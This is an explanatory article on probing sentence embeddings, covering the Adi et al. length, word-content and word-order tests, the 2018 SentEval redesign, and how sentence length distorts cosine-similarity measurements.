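# Testing what sentence embeddings retain: probes for sentence length, word identity and word order

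## What is a sentence embedding, and why test it without a task in mind?

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a whole sentence. The vector has a fixed size (768 numbers, for instance) whether the sentence has five words or fifty. The function or neural network that turns the sentence into the vector is called an encoder. Search, clustering and text classification all use embeddings, largely because comparing vectors takes little computation. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 65 hours with a network that has to process every pair together, and about five seconds with embeddings computed once per sentence.

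The numbers in a sentence embedding have no labels. No position in the list stands for the verb's tense or the third word, so nobody can tell by looking which facts about the sentence the embedding retains. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) proposed training a small classifier, now called a probe, to recover a property of the sentence from its embedding. They tested three simple properties: the sentence's length, the words it contains and the order of those words.

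### How encoders make a vector

Most encoders start from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents one word, and words with similar uses have similar lists. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two training methods behind word2vec, a widely used tool for making word vectors. In the first, continuous bag-of-words, the program averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, then predicts the missing word. In the second, skip-gram, it predicts the neighbours from a single word. Each wrong prediction changes the vectors slightly, which gradually brings words that appear in similar contexts closer together. Some relations between words correspond to directions in the space, so subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king"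 and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". On a test set of almost 20,000 such puzzles, this arithmetic gave the right word for 59% of the grammatical ones and 55% of those about meaning, using skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers.

The simplest way to get from words to a sentence is to average. For a sentence of n words with vectors w₁ to wₙ, the embedding is

s = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

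Addition ignores order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get exactly the same embedding. Papers call these averaged word vectors CBOW or bag-of-vectors. (CBOW is an unfortunate name, since it is also short for the continuous bag-of-words training method above. An averaged sentence embedding can use word vectors from any method, and Adi and colleagues in fact used skip-gram.)

A recurrent network does have access to word order, because it processes the words one at a time and updates a running vector, its hidden state, after each one. The state after the last word can serve as the embedding. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state each update overwrites. Which details remain in the final state depends a great deal on what the network is trained to do, and researchers have tried quite different training tasks.

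One way to train a sentence encoder is to have it help copy sentences. In an LSTM autoencoder, the encoder compresses a sentence into a vector, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the sentence from that vector word by word. Training adjusts both networks until the copy is close to the original, and the researchers then discard the decoder. This requires only raw text, because the correct output is the sentence itself. Adi and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a million Wikipedia sentences, using five vector sizes from 100 to 1,000 numbers.

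*Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) kept the encoder and decoder but changed the target. The model was trained on 11,038 books by unpublished authors, with about 74 million sentences. Two decoders have to use the embedding of one sentence to produce the sentence before it and the sentence after it. In the paper's illustration, the encoder gets "I could see the cat on the steps", and the decoders should produce "I got back home" and "This was strange". This training rewards keeping the exact wording of the middle sentence only so far as it helps to predict the neighbours.

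Other encoders learn from labels that people supplied. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) used 570,000 pairs of English sentences, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One encoder turns the two sentences into vectors u and v, and a classifier predicts the label from u, v, their element-by-element product and their absolute difference |u − v|. They also compared ways of getting a single vector from a recurrent network, such as taking the last state, averaging all the states (mean pooling), and keeping the largest value in each position across all the states (max pooling). Max pooling worked best. With an LSTM run over the sentence in both directions, it averaged 85.2% on a range of other tasks, against 83.1% for mean pooling.

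Translation can also serve as the training task, with the decoder producing the sentence in another language. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, trained encoders this way on about two million sentences of European Parliament proceedings, with French, German and Finnish as the target languages.

Most encoders today are transformers. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) at once, and uses attention to update each token's vector with information from the others. It outputs one vector per token. To get a single vector for the whole text, people usually average the token vectors or take the vector of the first or last token. This is not enough without further training. Reimers and Gurevych checked how well the closeness of vectors from BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, matched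 people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. They measured this by rank correlation, where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaging BERT's token vectors scored 54.8 and using the first token's vector scored 29.2, while averaging word vectors from GloVe scored 61.3. After training on labelled inference pairs, BERT with averaging scored 74.9.

Averaging has held up well since. Google's EmbeddingGemma (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) averages the token vectors from a 24-layer transformer and passes the mean through two linear maps to get 768 numbers. Part of its training is contrastive, moving the embedding of a query towards that of the passage that answers it and away from those of other passages. The team also tried a more elaborate pooling step with learned attention weights, but the plain mean did better. Unlike in the older method, each token's vector already depends on the words around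 it before the model averages, so word order can leave a trace in the result.

### What a task score leaves out

To test an embedding with a classifier, an experimenter first gives the classifier examples with the right answers, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The experimenter then tests it on held-out examples, which were not used in training, because a classifier can score well on familiar examples just by memorising them. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples it gets right.

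An accuracy means little without a baseline, the score one can reach without the embedding. On a yes-or-no question where half the answers are yes, guessing gives 50%. In Adi and colleagues' length test, which has eight possible answers, always giving the most common one yields 20.1%. Baselines can be much stronger. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) examines what embeddings reveal about the separate propositions in a text. Simply counting the tokens gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference annotation, higher than two of the three probes. With length held constant, the token count's correlation dropped to about zero, while the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. The embeddings therefore carried some information beyond length, which the raw scores alone would not have shown.

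Before 2016, researchers normally judged an encoder by how well its output served other tasks. Kiros and colleagues froze their encoder and trained linear classifiers on its output for eight tasks, including sentiment, question type and the relatedness of two sentences. Practice has not changed much. The standard benchmark for text embeddings is now MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) describes it as 58 benchmarks in eight categories, which include classification, clustering, retrieval and similarity. Someone choosing an encoder for a search engine needs such scores, but they are a poor guide to what information the vector contains.

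One problem is that real tasks draw on many properties of a sentence at once. For example, one standard classification set includes the sentence "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to", which should be classified as expressing an opinion. Conneau and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that it is hard to say how a system, or even a person, reaches that answer. So we can't tell from a correct answer what particular information the embedding contains.

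Tasks also have shortcuts. SICK is a widely used collection of sentence pairs, some of which contradict each other. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, cite a finding that the presence of a negation is enough to identify 86.4% of the contradictory pairs. An encoder that registered "not" and little else could therefore identify most of them.

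Similarity ratings have the same weakness, as the GloVe result above shows fairly starkly. Averaging word vectors discards their order, yet the averages beat the untuned transformer, so an embedding can get a respectable similarity score without recording order. Errors are just as hard to interpret. Kiros and colleagues list the pair "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle", which people rated 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. A linear model on top of skip-thought vectors predicted 4.4. The score doesn't show whether the vectors had lost who was doing what to whom, or whether the information was there and the linear model failed to pick it up.

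The complaint is still current, and it extends beyond text. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a ranking test rewards an embedding only for the details that distinguish the right candidate from the wrong ones, so an embedding can lose everything else without scoring lower. They tested seven encoders on images by having a language model answer questions about a picture from its embedding alone. The encoders scored between 28 and 33 out of 100, while a reference model with access to the picture scored 84.

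### Asking for one property at a time

Adi and colleagues objected that comparing encoders by task scores is coarse and supports no general conclusions about what the vectors contain. They instead tested isolated properties without an application, starting with what they considered the three most basic characteristics of any sequence: its length, the items in it, and their order. The right answers for these can be taken directly from the text, without human judgement. The encoder stays frozen, so the probe can use only what the vector already contains. Because the method uses only the encoder's output, it applies equally to an average of word vectors, an LSTM or a transformer.

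Others had much the same idea that year. Shi and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to identify grammatical features from sentence vectors, such as the tense of the main verb or the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree. Ettinger and colleagues tested for meaning, using sentences that all contained the word "school" and training a classifier to tell whether the school was doing the action or undergoing it. The classifier was 91% accurate with skip-thought vectors but no better than chance with two kinds of averaged word vectors, although all three had given perfect scores in a test of whether a sentence contained "school".

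A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. If no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, Adi and colleagues conclude that the property is not encoded, which they qualify as "not encoded in a useful way". The qualification is needed because a failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier, with this much training data, could not find the property. A larger network might still be able to extract it. Adi and colleagues respond by considering how people are likely to use the embedding. Someone who plans to put a small classifier on top of it gains nothing from information that small classifiers cannot reach. They also tried different depths, layer sizes and learning rates for the probe, which makes it less likely that a failure was due to a badly trained classifier.

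If the probe clearly beats the baseline, the property is decodable, meaning that some function of the vector, simple enough to learn from examples, gives the right answer for new sentences. This result depends on both the vector and the probe. It doesn't show whether a system that works with the embedding uses the property.

Adi and colleagues acknowledged that their three tests are narrow. Length, words and order are surface properties, and an encoder could preserve all of them without capturing syntax or meaning, as an autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would. The tests also have no direct link to an application. Adi and colleagues suggested that a record of length and order probably helps with parsing and a record of the words with text classification, but they ran no experiment to check this. They also cautioned that their results, which came only from English Wikipedia, may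 not carry over to other text. They left tests of syntax and meaning for later work. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues took up much of that work with ten probing tasks, only two of which, length and word content, concern the surface of the sentence.

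## How do the three tests work, and where do their labels come from?

The three tests differ in what the probe has to predict, and in whether it needs any input besides the sentence embedding.

### The 2016 version

Adi and colleagues used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, each between 5 and 70 words long. They made the probes' training examples from 150,000 of these, used 25,000 for development (choosing the probe's settings and deciding when to stop training), and kept 25,000 for the final test. All 200,000 were also among the million sentences on which they had trained the encoders. They chose this overlap deliberately, to examine each encoder on what were presumably its best embeddings. Because the encoders, unlike the probes, were trained on the test sentences, the scores could well be lower on other text.

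In the length test, the probe's only input is the sentence embedding, and it has to choose between eight ranges of word counts: 5–8, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25, 26–29, 30–33 and 34–70. These ranges are a fairly coarse measure, since they separate sentences of 8 and 9 words but group sentences of 34 and 70 words together. An answer that is off by one range also counts as just as wrong as one that is off by six. Short sentences are the most common, with 5,182 test sentences in the 5–8 range against 1,084 in the 34–70 range, so always answering "5–8" is right about a fifth of the time.

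In the word-content test, the probe has to decide whether a given word occurs in the sentence. Its input is the sentence embedding and the word's vector, joined end to end. Each sentence supplies one example where the answer is yes and one where it is no. Adi and colleagues picked a random word from the sentence for the yes example, and required the word in each no example to be the yes word for some other sentence in the dataset. They added this requirement because they found that choosing absent words at random from the whole corpus pushed the probes towards memorising words. If "isotope" came up several times as an absent word and never as a present one, the probe could learn to answer no whenever it got the vector for "isotope", and ignore the sentence embedding. Under the requirement, "isotope" needs the answer yes at least once, and the probe can tell the two cases apart only by using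 the sentence embedding.

The rule doesn't make yes and no equally frequent for each word, though. "The" occurs in most English sentences, so it probably appears more often as a positive than as a negative, which could slightly raise a probe's accuracy. Researchers can check for such leaks by retraining the probe with random vectors in place of the sentence embeddings. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) did this in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* for their own version of the tests, which used sentences generated by a program from a small vocabulary. They also tried random vectors in place of the words. The probes dropped to chance both times, so in their data neither the sentence embedding nor the word was enough on its own.

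For the word-order test, Adi and colleagues picked two random words from each sentence and gave the probe three vectors joined together, one for the sentence and one for each word. The probe decides whether the first word it was given came before the second in the sentence. Every pair appears once in its original order, where the answer is yes, and once flipped, where the answer is no, so the baseline is 50%. A probe can still exploit common patterns in English word order, such as "the" coming before its noun, without using the sentence embedding.

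Take the sentence "Heavy rain flooded the old palace", leaving off the full stop. Suppose the random draws pick "flooded" as the word it contains, "violin" as the word it lacks (some other sentence having supplied "violin" as a positive), and "rain" and "palace" as the pair. The sentence then yields five training examples. If sentence and word vectors have 300 numbers each, one of the sizes that Adi and colleagues used, the examples look like this:

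| Test | Vectors in the input | Numbers in the input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | sentence | 300 | 5–8 words |
| Word content | sentence, "flooded" | 600 | yes |
| Word content | sentence, "violin" | 600 | no |
| Word order | sentence, "rain", "palace" | 900 | yes |
| Word order | sentence, "palace", "rain" | 900 | no |

The sentence has fifteen possible word pairs, and the test uses one of them. The whole training set contains 150,000 examples for length and 300,000 for each of the other two tests.

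The probe has the same design throughout, a small network with a single hidden layer as wide as its input. If x is the input, the network computes

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

and then turns h into one probability per possible answer. W and b hold the weights that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the 300-number setting, W has 90,000 weights for the length test and 810,000 for the word-order test, because the longer input also makes the hidden layer wider. During training, a technique known as dropout sets 80% of the hidden values to zero at random, which makes memorising individual examples harder. Training stops after five passes through the data without improvement on the development sentences.

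The hidden layer is not a luxury. As Ettinger and colleagues noted, a linear classifier is not an option once the word in question varies from example to example. A linear classifier for the word-content test would compute

score = a·s + b·w + c

where s is the sentence embedding, w is the word vector, and a, b and c are weights, and it would answer yes if the score is above zero. Now take two sentences, s and s′, with a word w that occurs only in the first and a word w′ that occurs only in the second. The answer should be yes for (s, w) and (s′, w′), and no for (s, w′) and (s′, w). But the scores of the two yes pairs add up to exactly the same total as the scores of the two no pairs, since each total contains s, s′, w and w′ once. No choice of weights can put both yes pairs above zero and both no pairs below it. The probe has to respond to the combination of word and sentence, and a hidden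 layer makes that possible.

### Labels computed from the text

A program splits each sentence into words, then counts them for the length label, checks whether a given word is among them for the word-content label, and compares the positions of two words for the word-order label. A few lines of code can label a million sentences this way. The labels are exact, apart from conventions such as whether a full stop counts as a word. Conneau and colleagues put the highest achievable score on their length and word-content tests at 100%, because a patient person could always find the right answer.

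By contrast, Conneau and colleagues' 2018 set of ten tests includes one for parse-tree depth, whose labels can't be determined from the text alone. A parse tree groups the words of a sentence into phrases and those phrases into larger ones, up to the whole sentence. Its depth is the length of the longest path from the top down to a word. To label "Heavy rain flooded the old palace", someone has to decide that "the old palace" is a phrase, that it combines with "flooded" into a larger one, and how many levels to draw in between. Conneau and colleagues used an automatic parser, and one of them then checked 200 of the test sentences by hand. The parser's tree-depth label was right for 84% of them.

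So a vector with perfect information about the tree would still be marked wrong wherever the parser had made a mistake. An encoder can also score too high if it learns the parser's errors. Conneau and colleagues give this explanation for one encoder in the 2018 study, which had learned to produce the same parser's trees and beat the ceiling set by the parser's accuracy on several grammatical tests. Word counts avoid these problems because they don't depend on a parser.

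Because the labels take little work to produce, the tests are also easy to adapt to new kinds of text. In *Probing Datasets for Noisy Texts*, Shatte, Kasthuriarachchy and Chetty (2021) rebuilt five probing tests for tweets. They used the same eight length ranges as the 2016 test and reduced the word-content test to ten common words to suit the number of annotated tweets they had. Their tree-depth test still requires parsing every tweet.

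### What word vectors do to the result

When the probe is also given word vectors, its score no longer depends on the sentence embedding alone. Conneau and colleagues describe the extra vectors as "polluting" an evaluation that is supposed to be about sentences. The problem is clearest in the word-order test, because a word's vector reflects how people use the word, including its part of speech, and this is often enough to guess which of two words came first.

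In the word-content test, the probe gets a sentence embedding and a word vector. An averaged embedding contains each word's original vector, divided by the number of words, so the probe can look for a resemblance between the two. An LSTM transforms each word many times before the final state. If its score is low, the encoder may have lost the word or kept it in a form that no longer resembles the original vector. Ettinger and colleagues doubted that it was safe to assume a resemblance, so they tried identifying the word by a one-hot vector instead. This is a list with one position per word, with a 1 for the word in question and 0 everywhere else, so it carries no information about the word's meaning or use. When they repeated the 2016 word-content test both ways, the accuracies were almost the same, so resemblance seems to matter less than one might fear, at least for this test. With one-hot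 vectors, however, the probe has to learn from scratch how each word shows up in a sentence embedding. It must therefore be asked about every word during training, which is why Ettinger and colleagues used only 14 nouns and verbs.

Word vectors also make probe scores harder to compare. Encoders use word vectors of different kinds and sizes, so two probes may differ in more than the sentence embeddings they receive. The problem arises even within the 2016 study, because Adi and colleagues always made the word vectors the same size as the sentence embedding. Going from 100 to 1,000 numbers gave the probe more detailed information about both the words and the sentence, so a change in score could come from either.

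### The 2018 version

Conneau and colleagues redesigned the tests so that the sentence embedding is the only input. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from the Toronto Book Corpus, the collection of books used for skip-thought vectors. Each test has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for evaluation. The researchers wanted large training sets so that a probe with hidden layers could learn its task even if the encoder stored the property in a complicated way. Unlike in the 2016 study, the encoders had not trained on the test sentences. One encoder was trained on the same books, but Conneau and colleagues removed the probing sentences first.

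The length test needed the least change because it never used word vectors. It now has six length ranges of about four words each. No sentence is longer than 28 words, so the test gives no information about longer sentences, for which a fixed-size vector must hold the most information.

For word content, Conneau and colleagues picked 1,000 words ranked between 2,000 and 3,000 by frequency in the corpus, and collected sentences that contain exactly one of them. The probe has to identify that word. Their conference slides give the example "Helen took a pen from her purse and wrote something on her cocktail napkin", where the answer is "wrote", the only listed word. The full list appears in Hugging Face's *Linguistic Probing Benchmark from SentEval* (2020), a program for loading the released data. It reads like the vocabulary of popular fiction, with many first names and words such as "werewolf"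 and "dagger".

The argument against linear classifiers no longer applies, because the word is now part of the answer instead of the input. The probe can learn a separate set of weights for each of the 1,000 words and choose the word with the highest score. Conneau and colleagues found that logistic regression, a linear classifier, consistently did better on this test than a network with a hidden layer.

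The new form covers much less of the sentence. An embedding that preserved "palace" and lost "rain", "flooded" and "old" would get full marks. The list leaves out very common words, so the test can't show whether a vector retains "not", for example. The probe also never has to recognise that a word is absent, because every sentence contains one of the 1,000 words and the probe only has to pick the likeliest. With 100,000 training sentences, it has roughly 100 examples of each word, and it can't identify words outside the list. The paired form can at least be used to test for any word that has a vector.

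Word order was harder to convert, because a probe can't predict which of two words came first unless it is also given the two words. Conneau and colleagues replaced that question with the bigram-shift test. They left some sentences intact and swapped two adjacent words (a bigram) in others, and the probe has to classify each sentence as intact or swapped. For example, "Heavy rain flooded the old palace" could be left as it is or changed to "Heavy rain the flooded old palace". Again, nobody has to label the sentences by hand, because the program that makes the swaps also records them. A few swaps happen to produce an acceptable sentence, but when crowd workers judged 1,000 of the test sentences, the majority verdict was right for 98%.

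Because averaging ignores order, averaged word vectors should score about 50% on bigram shift, and a much higher score would point to a flaw in the data. But the test no longer measures whether one can recover the order of the words. The probe needs only some sign that the sentence is odd, not information about which words moved or where they stood. An embedding could even record the position of every word perfectly and still score badly, because the probe would have to learn from its 100,000 examples which orders English allows. Conneau and colleagues therefore class bigram shift as a test of syntax. The test also swaps only adjacent words, so a probe could pass without any information about whether "rain" came before "palace", four words apart. Even common word pairs help to predict the label, since a simple classifier that used only the words and bigrams of the sentence, with no encoder,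 reached 63.8%.

According to the 2018 study, every class has the same number of sentences, so always giving the same answer should score 16.7% on the test with six length ranges and 0.1% on the test with 1,000 words. The reported scores for this baseline are 20.0% and 0.5%, so the test sets are apparently not quite balanced.

Conneau and colleagues also tried to remove nuisance variables, meaning properties that go along with the one under test and let a probe get the answer indirectly. Tree depth has an obvious one. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe could do well on tree depth by reading the length, which some encoders record very accurately. To prevent this, they chose the sentences so that depth and length were no longer correlated. The set includes, for example, a 22-token sentence with a depth of only 5, which gets its length from a list ("my past, my fears, and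 my thoughts") instead of from nested clauses. They then checked the result with a classifier whose only input was the sentence's length. It scored 18.1%, against 17.9% for always giving the commonest depth, so length had become practically useless. (The paper gives eight depths, from 5 to 12, while Hugging Face lists seven, from 5 to 11.)

In the test of whether the main verb is in the past or present tense, a probe could succeed by memorising that "said" means past and "says" means present. To prevent this, Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main-verb form in the test sentences had also been a main-verb form in training. They did not report balancing this test for length, and the length-only classifier got 56.5% on it, compared with 50% for guessing.

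## How can a vector reveal the length of its sentence?

An average of word vectors retains some information about sentence length, even though averaging divides by the number of words. Adi and colleagues did not expect it to record length at all, but the probes in their length test were right for 45% to 65% of sentences, depending on the size of the vectors, against a baseline of about 20%.

The LSTM autoencoders' length scores are easier to explain, reaching 82% to 87% once the vectors were large enough. The hidden state changes with every word, so it can include something like a running count. Training also encourages this, because the decoder has to stop after the right number of words to make a good copy. Length scores stayed fairly stable for vectors of 300 dimensions or more, even though the decoders' copies kept improving, so a few hundred dimensions were apparently enough for whatever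 these encoders recorded about length.

Skip-thought vectors scored 82.1% on length, but they are only loosely comparable with the other vectors, since they have 4,800 numbers and come from a model trained on different text. A more informative result is that their score fell to 68.2% on sentences whose words Adi and colleagues had put in random order, while the autoencoders' scores stayed about the same. Skip-thought models are trained to predict neighbouring sentences, which doesn't require a word count as such, and their vectors seem to have recorded length partly through patterns of normal English that scrambling destroys. Scrambling leaves averaged word vectors unchanged. More training can lower length scores, as it did in Conneau and colleagues' 2018 study.

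### Why an average of many words is a short vector

Word choice explains only a small part of how the averages reveal length. Long sentences probably contain more commas and more words like "which" and "although", and the average might lean towards the vectors of those words. But when Adi and colleagues replaced every word of every sentence with a random word from the dictionary and ran the length test again, accuracy fell only slightly.

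Adi and colleagues then looked at each vector's norm, or geometric length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For averages with 300 numbers, the norm went down as sentences got longer, and they took this to be one of the main reasons for the high scores. The effect surprised them, though they point out that it follows from standard statistics. In any one position, some words have a positive number and others a negative one, and these cancel out more completely in an average of fifty words than in an average of five.

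The size of the effect is not hard to work out. Suppose that each word vector is an independent random draw from the same distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The only part of Σ that matters here is its trace, tr(Σ), which is the sum of the variances in all positions, or equivalently the average squared distance between a word vector and μ. The squared norm of the average s is the dot product of s with itself:

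‖s‖² = (1/n²) × (the sum of wᵢ·wⱼ over all i and j)

This sum has n² terms. In n of them i and j are the same, so the term is the squared norm of a single word vector, with an expected value of ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ). Each of the other n(n − 1) terms multiplies two independent vectors and has an expected value of ‖μ‖². Adding everything up and dividing by n² gives

E‖s‖² = ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n

The first part is the same for every sentence, and the second shrinks as words are added. For example, if ‖μ‖² = 0.01 and tr(Σ) = 1, the words differ a lot compared with what they have in common. The expected squared norm for five words is then 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, which corresponds to a norm of about 0.46. The norm falls to about 0.24 for 20 words and 0.17 for 50.

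Most of the drop occurs at short lengths. Going from 5 to 10 words lowers the norm by 0.13, while going from 45 to 50 lowers it by less than 0.01. Adi and colleagues saw the same levelling off in their data. If the 300 positions vary independently, equally and according to a normal distribution, a sentence's squared norm typically differs from the expected value by about 8%. The expected squared norm drops by 36% between 6.5 and 10.5 words, the midpoints of the two shortest ranges in the test, so a probe can usually tell such sentences apart. It drops by only 10% between 27.5 and 31.5 words, so mistakes should be common. Under this model, accuracy should be well above the baseline but well short of perfect, as Adi and colleagues found. They did not report how well a probe does with the norm alone, so it's unclear how much of the 45% to 65% accuracy the norm accounts for.

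The probe's hidden layer probably helped. Under these assumptions, sentence length changes the spread of each number in s but not its expected value, so a linear classifier is of little use. A hidden layer can respond to the size of a number regardless of its sign, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Adding up these absolute values gives a rough measure of the norm.

### Rescaling the vectors

Many systems rescale each embedding to a norm of 1 before comparing it with others. This discards the norm, but the vector's direction still contains some information about the sentence's length.

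The usual way to compare directions is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and rescaling doesn't affect it. The expected dot product of s and μ is ‖μ‖² for a sentence of any length. Because the norm of s shrinks as n grows, the cosine has to rise:

cos(s, μ) ≈ ‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n)

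In other words, the differences between the words cancel and what they have in common remains, so the average of a long sentence points more nearly in the direction of μ. Two long sentences with nothing to do with each other both lean that way, which also makes them more similar to each other. For two unrelated sentences, the expected cosine is roughly the product of their cosines with μ. With the same values as before:

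| Words in the sentence | Norm of the average | Cosine with μ | Cosine of two unrelated sentences of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

This second signal depends on μ. If the word vectors averaged exactly zero, sentence vectors would have no common direction to lean towards, and rescaling would remove almost all of the length information. Adi and colleagues treat the numbers as centred roughly around zero, so their explanation covers the norm but not the direction.

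In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) derive the same formulas for the case where the variance is equal in all directions. They also checked the formulas on random vectors, without any language or model. In each of 200 pairs, one vector was the average of 100 random vectors and the other was the average of 100 to 333. According to the formula, the cosine should rise from about 0.71 to 0.79 as the second average includes more vectors, and the simulated cosines followed this prediction.

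This explanation applies to averages of static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. Even there, the words of a real sentence are not independent, since a sentence with "palace" in it is more likely than most to contain "king". A transformer's token vectors are not static, and the network may record length in ways unrelated to averaging. The averaging model is only suggestive for transformers, and the evidence is mixed. Mitra and Kumar averaged the token vectors of Mistral-7B, a language model, for English sentences and their translations. The ratio between the two token counts explained 23% of the variation in cosine for French and 33% for German. In CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, averaging the caption's tokens produced almost no dependence on length.

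### When length passes for agreement

Researchers often use the average cosine between texts' embeddings to measure how alike the texts are, so a trace of length in the embeddings can distort their results. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found this distortion in an earlier study by Liu, which compared two political forums on Reddit, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, from 2019 to 2025. For each month, Liu averaged the cosine over pairs of comments, using embeddings made by averaging the token vectors of DeBERTa, a transformer not trained for sentence similarity. After December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the average cosine for right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives was 0.0081 higher than its earlier trend predicted. The average for left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal changed much less, so it looked as if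 only one political group's writing had become more uniform since ChatGPT's release.

The conservative comments had also become shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stayed about the same length. If shorter comments have lower cosines, the measured similarity will fall until 2022 and then level off. A straight line fitted to the years of decline keeps going down, so the similarities in the flat years that follow lie above it and appear in the statistics as a jump.

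To see how much length mattered, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one down to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, the average cosine between comments rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase of 0.064, from the same comments, is eight times the reported jump. Uncut comments showed the same pattern, with random pairs averaging 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120.

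The averaging formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but overestimates its size. For two texts of equal length, it implies that a cosine of 0.904 at 10 words should rise to about 0.993 at 150, but the actual cosine was 0.968. One likely reason is that the words of a comment share a topic and a style, and this shared part does not cancel out however long the comment gets.

Liu and Shu then ran what they call a placebo, replacing every comment with a random one of nearly the same length, drawn from all users and all months, and recalculating the monthly similarities. This removed any link to politics or date and kept only the distribution of lengths. In the real data, the difference between the two groups' shifts after December 2022 was 0.0089. Over fifty placebo runs it averaged 0.0072, so length alone reproduced 81% of the political asymmetry. More than half of those runs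 would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Placebo comments are real comments, so the short ones may cover different topics from the long ones. Liu and Shu therefore also built artificial months from a single pool of 8,000 long comments, cutting each comment to a length drawn from the real distribution for that group and month. Every artificial month had the same mix of topics and authors, and the asymmetry was still 78% as large as the real one.

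The effect of length depended heavily on the encoder. Liu and Shu repeated the tests with BGE and mpnet, two encoders trained for sentence similarity. When they cut comments to different lengths, mpnet's average cosine stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend, while BGE's rose from 0.452 to 0.612, a bigger change than DeBERTa's. So training for similarity does not by itself prevent length effects. A comment's cosine with the average of all embeddings, the closest measure here to cos(s, μ), correlated with the logarithm of its length at 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE.

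Subtracting the average embedding from every vector takes out the common direction, but it didn't work well as a remedy. After this step and another rescaling, DeBERTa's average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, so very short comments again looked like one another, as did very long ones. Comparing only comments of similar length worked better. When Liu and Shu sorted the comments into five length groups and averaged the similarity within each, the asymmetry was no longer statistically significant with any of the three encoders. They chose this correction after seeing the problem, which is a reason for some caution, but the placebo result does not depend on it.

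The same error can arise when texts get longer. After ChatGPT appeared, the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux, both question-and-answer sites. DeBERTa's cosines rose sharply on both, but the placebo rose even more. Without the placebo, a researcher could easily have reported the rise as AI making technical writing more uniform. On the question-and-answer data, BGE was almost unaffected by length, and mpnet's cosines fell with length up to about 40 words, so an encoder's behavior on one kind of text isn't enough to predict the error on another.

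### More words or more content?

The first 150 words of a comment usually have more varied content than the first ten, so it isn't clear from the truncation experiment whether the embeddings respond to length or to that variety.

In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) questioned how well contrastively trained encoders cope with changes in length. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reported that the embeddings of longer texts crowd into a narrow region, and attributed this to attention, which smooths away the differences between tokens more strongly as the input grows. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider this explanation incomplete. They attribute the crowding to pooling, the step that merges many vectors into one, together with changes of meaning within the text.

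They tested this by repeating a sentence up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that followed it, or joining it to random sentences from the same collection. If length itself were responsible, all three ways of lengthening a sentence should have similar effects. With a large version of BGE and a collection of scientific abstracts, repetition moved the embeddings only slightly closer together. Joining consecutive sentences had a stronger effect, and joining ten random ones reduced the average distance between embeddings about three times as much as repetition did.

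The averaging formula helps to make sense of this. The variation cancels only because each new word is an independent draw, and a repeated sentence brings no new draws. Its average word vector is exactly the same as before, although it has ten times as many words. So n is better understood as the amount of different material in the text than as a word count. Gao and colleagues prove a related result for whole sentences. If k sentence vectors have norm 1 and the average cosine distance between them (1 minus the cosine) is C, the squared norm of their average is

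1 − C(k − 1)/k

For ten sentences with C = 0.4, the squared norm of the pooled vector is 0.64, so its norm is 0.8. The average distance between a sentence and the pooled vector is 1 minus this norm, or 0.2. For ten copies of one sentence, C is zero and the pooled vector is identical to the original.

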